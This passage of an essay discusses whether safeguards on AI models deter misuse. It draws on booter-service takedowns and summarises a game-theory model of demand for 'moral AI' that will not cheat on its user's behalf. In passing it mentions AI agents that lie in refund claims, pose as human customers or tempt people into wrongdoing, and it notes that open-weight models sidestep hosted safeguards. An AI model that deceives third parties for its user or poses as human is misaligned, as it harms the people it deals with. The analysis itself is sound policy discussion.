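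The history of booters suggests that when a service is disrupted, some of the activity moves elsewhere, but not all of it. After the forum closed its booter market in 2016, a replacement forum attracted almost 800 members. When the FBI closed two of the three largest booters in December 2018, the third ended up with about 60% of the market, yet the total number of attacks stayed below trend for ten weeks. Collier and colleagues also cite a study of vDOS customers who paid through PayPal, which found that only 11% switched to Bitcoin after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. This small inconvenience apparently stopped many of the rest from buying attacks from vDOS, though some may have gone to a competitor.

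Running an open-weight model is more inconvenient than paying in Bitcoin because it takes a suitable computer and some skill. It may become easier, since an AI agent can help with the installation. For now, safeguards on hosted models probably deter impulsive employees better than professional thieves. These safeguards are still useful if many of the people whom AI agents tempt into wrongdoing are beginners.

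Another worry is that restrained AI systems will lose their customers. In November 2026, Ao and Wu published a mathematical model of this in which people meet in pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. For example, both might get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat each other, while a person who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if they think the other person will. Nobody can see which type anyone else is, so if there are too few conditional cooperators, everybody cheats and gets 1.

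A "moral AI" in this model can't cheat on its user's behalf, and the other person can see that the user has chosen it. That makes the user's promise to cooperate credible, so a conditional cooperator will cooperate in return and both get 3. But a selfish person who meets the same user can safely cheat and take 5, so selfish people do better on average. Ao and Wu assume that the more successful type becomes more common over time, so the cooperators, who were the ones who wanted the moral AI, dwindle until nobody uses it.

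The result depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. When they can refuse, Ao and Wu find an equilibrium in which both cooperators and selfish people choose moral AI and turn away anyone who uses an unrestricted system. The selfish then have nobody to exploit, and the cooperators stop dwindling. In other possible outcomes, the selfish still gain ground.

The model contains no data, and its moral AI protects only the other party to a deal, whereas most guardrails also protect third parties. Human character is also likely to change more slowly than software. But the model suggests that the other party could keep restrained AI systems in demand. A thief will never prefer an AI agent that refuses to lie, but a shop could refuse to process refund claims from AI agents that would lie. The shop would need an identifier that certifies an AI agent's limits, which Agent Cards do not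 yet do, and a way to recognise AI agents pretending to be human customers.
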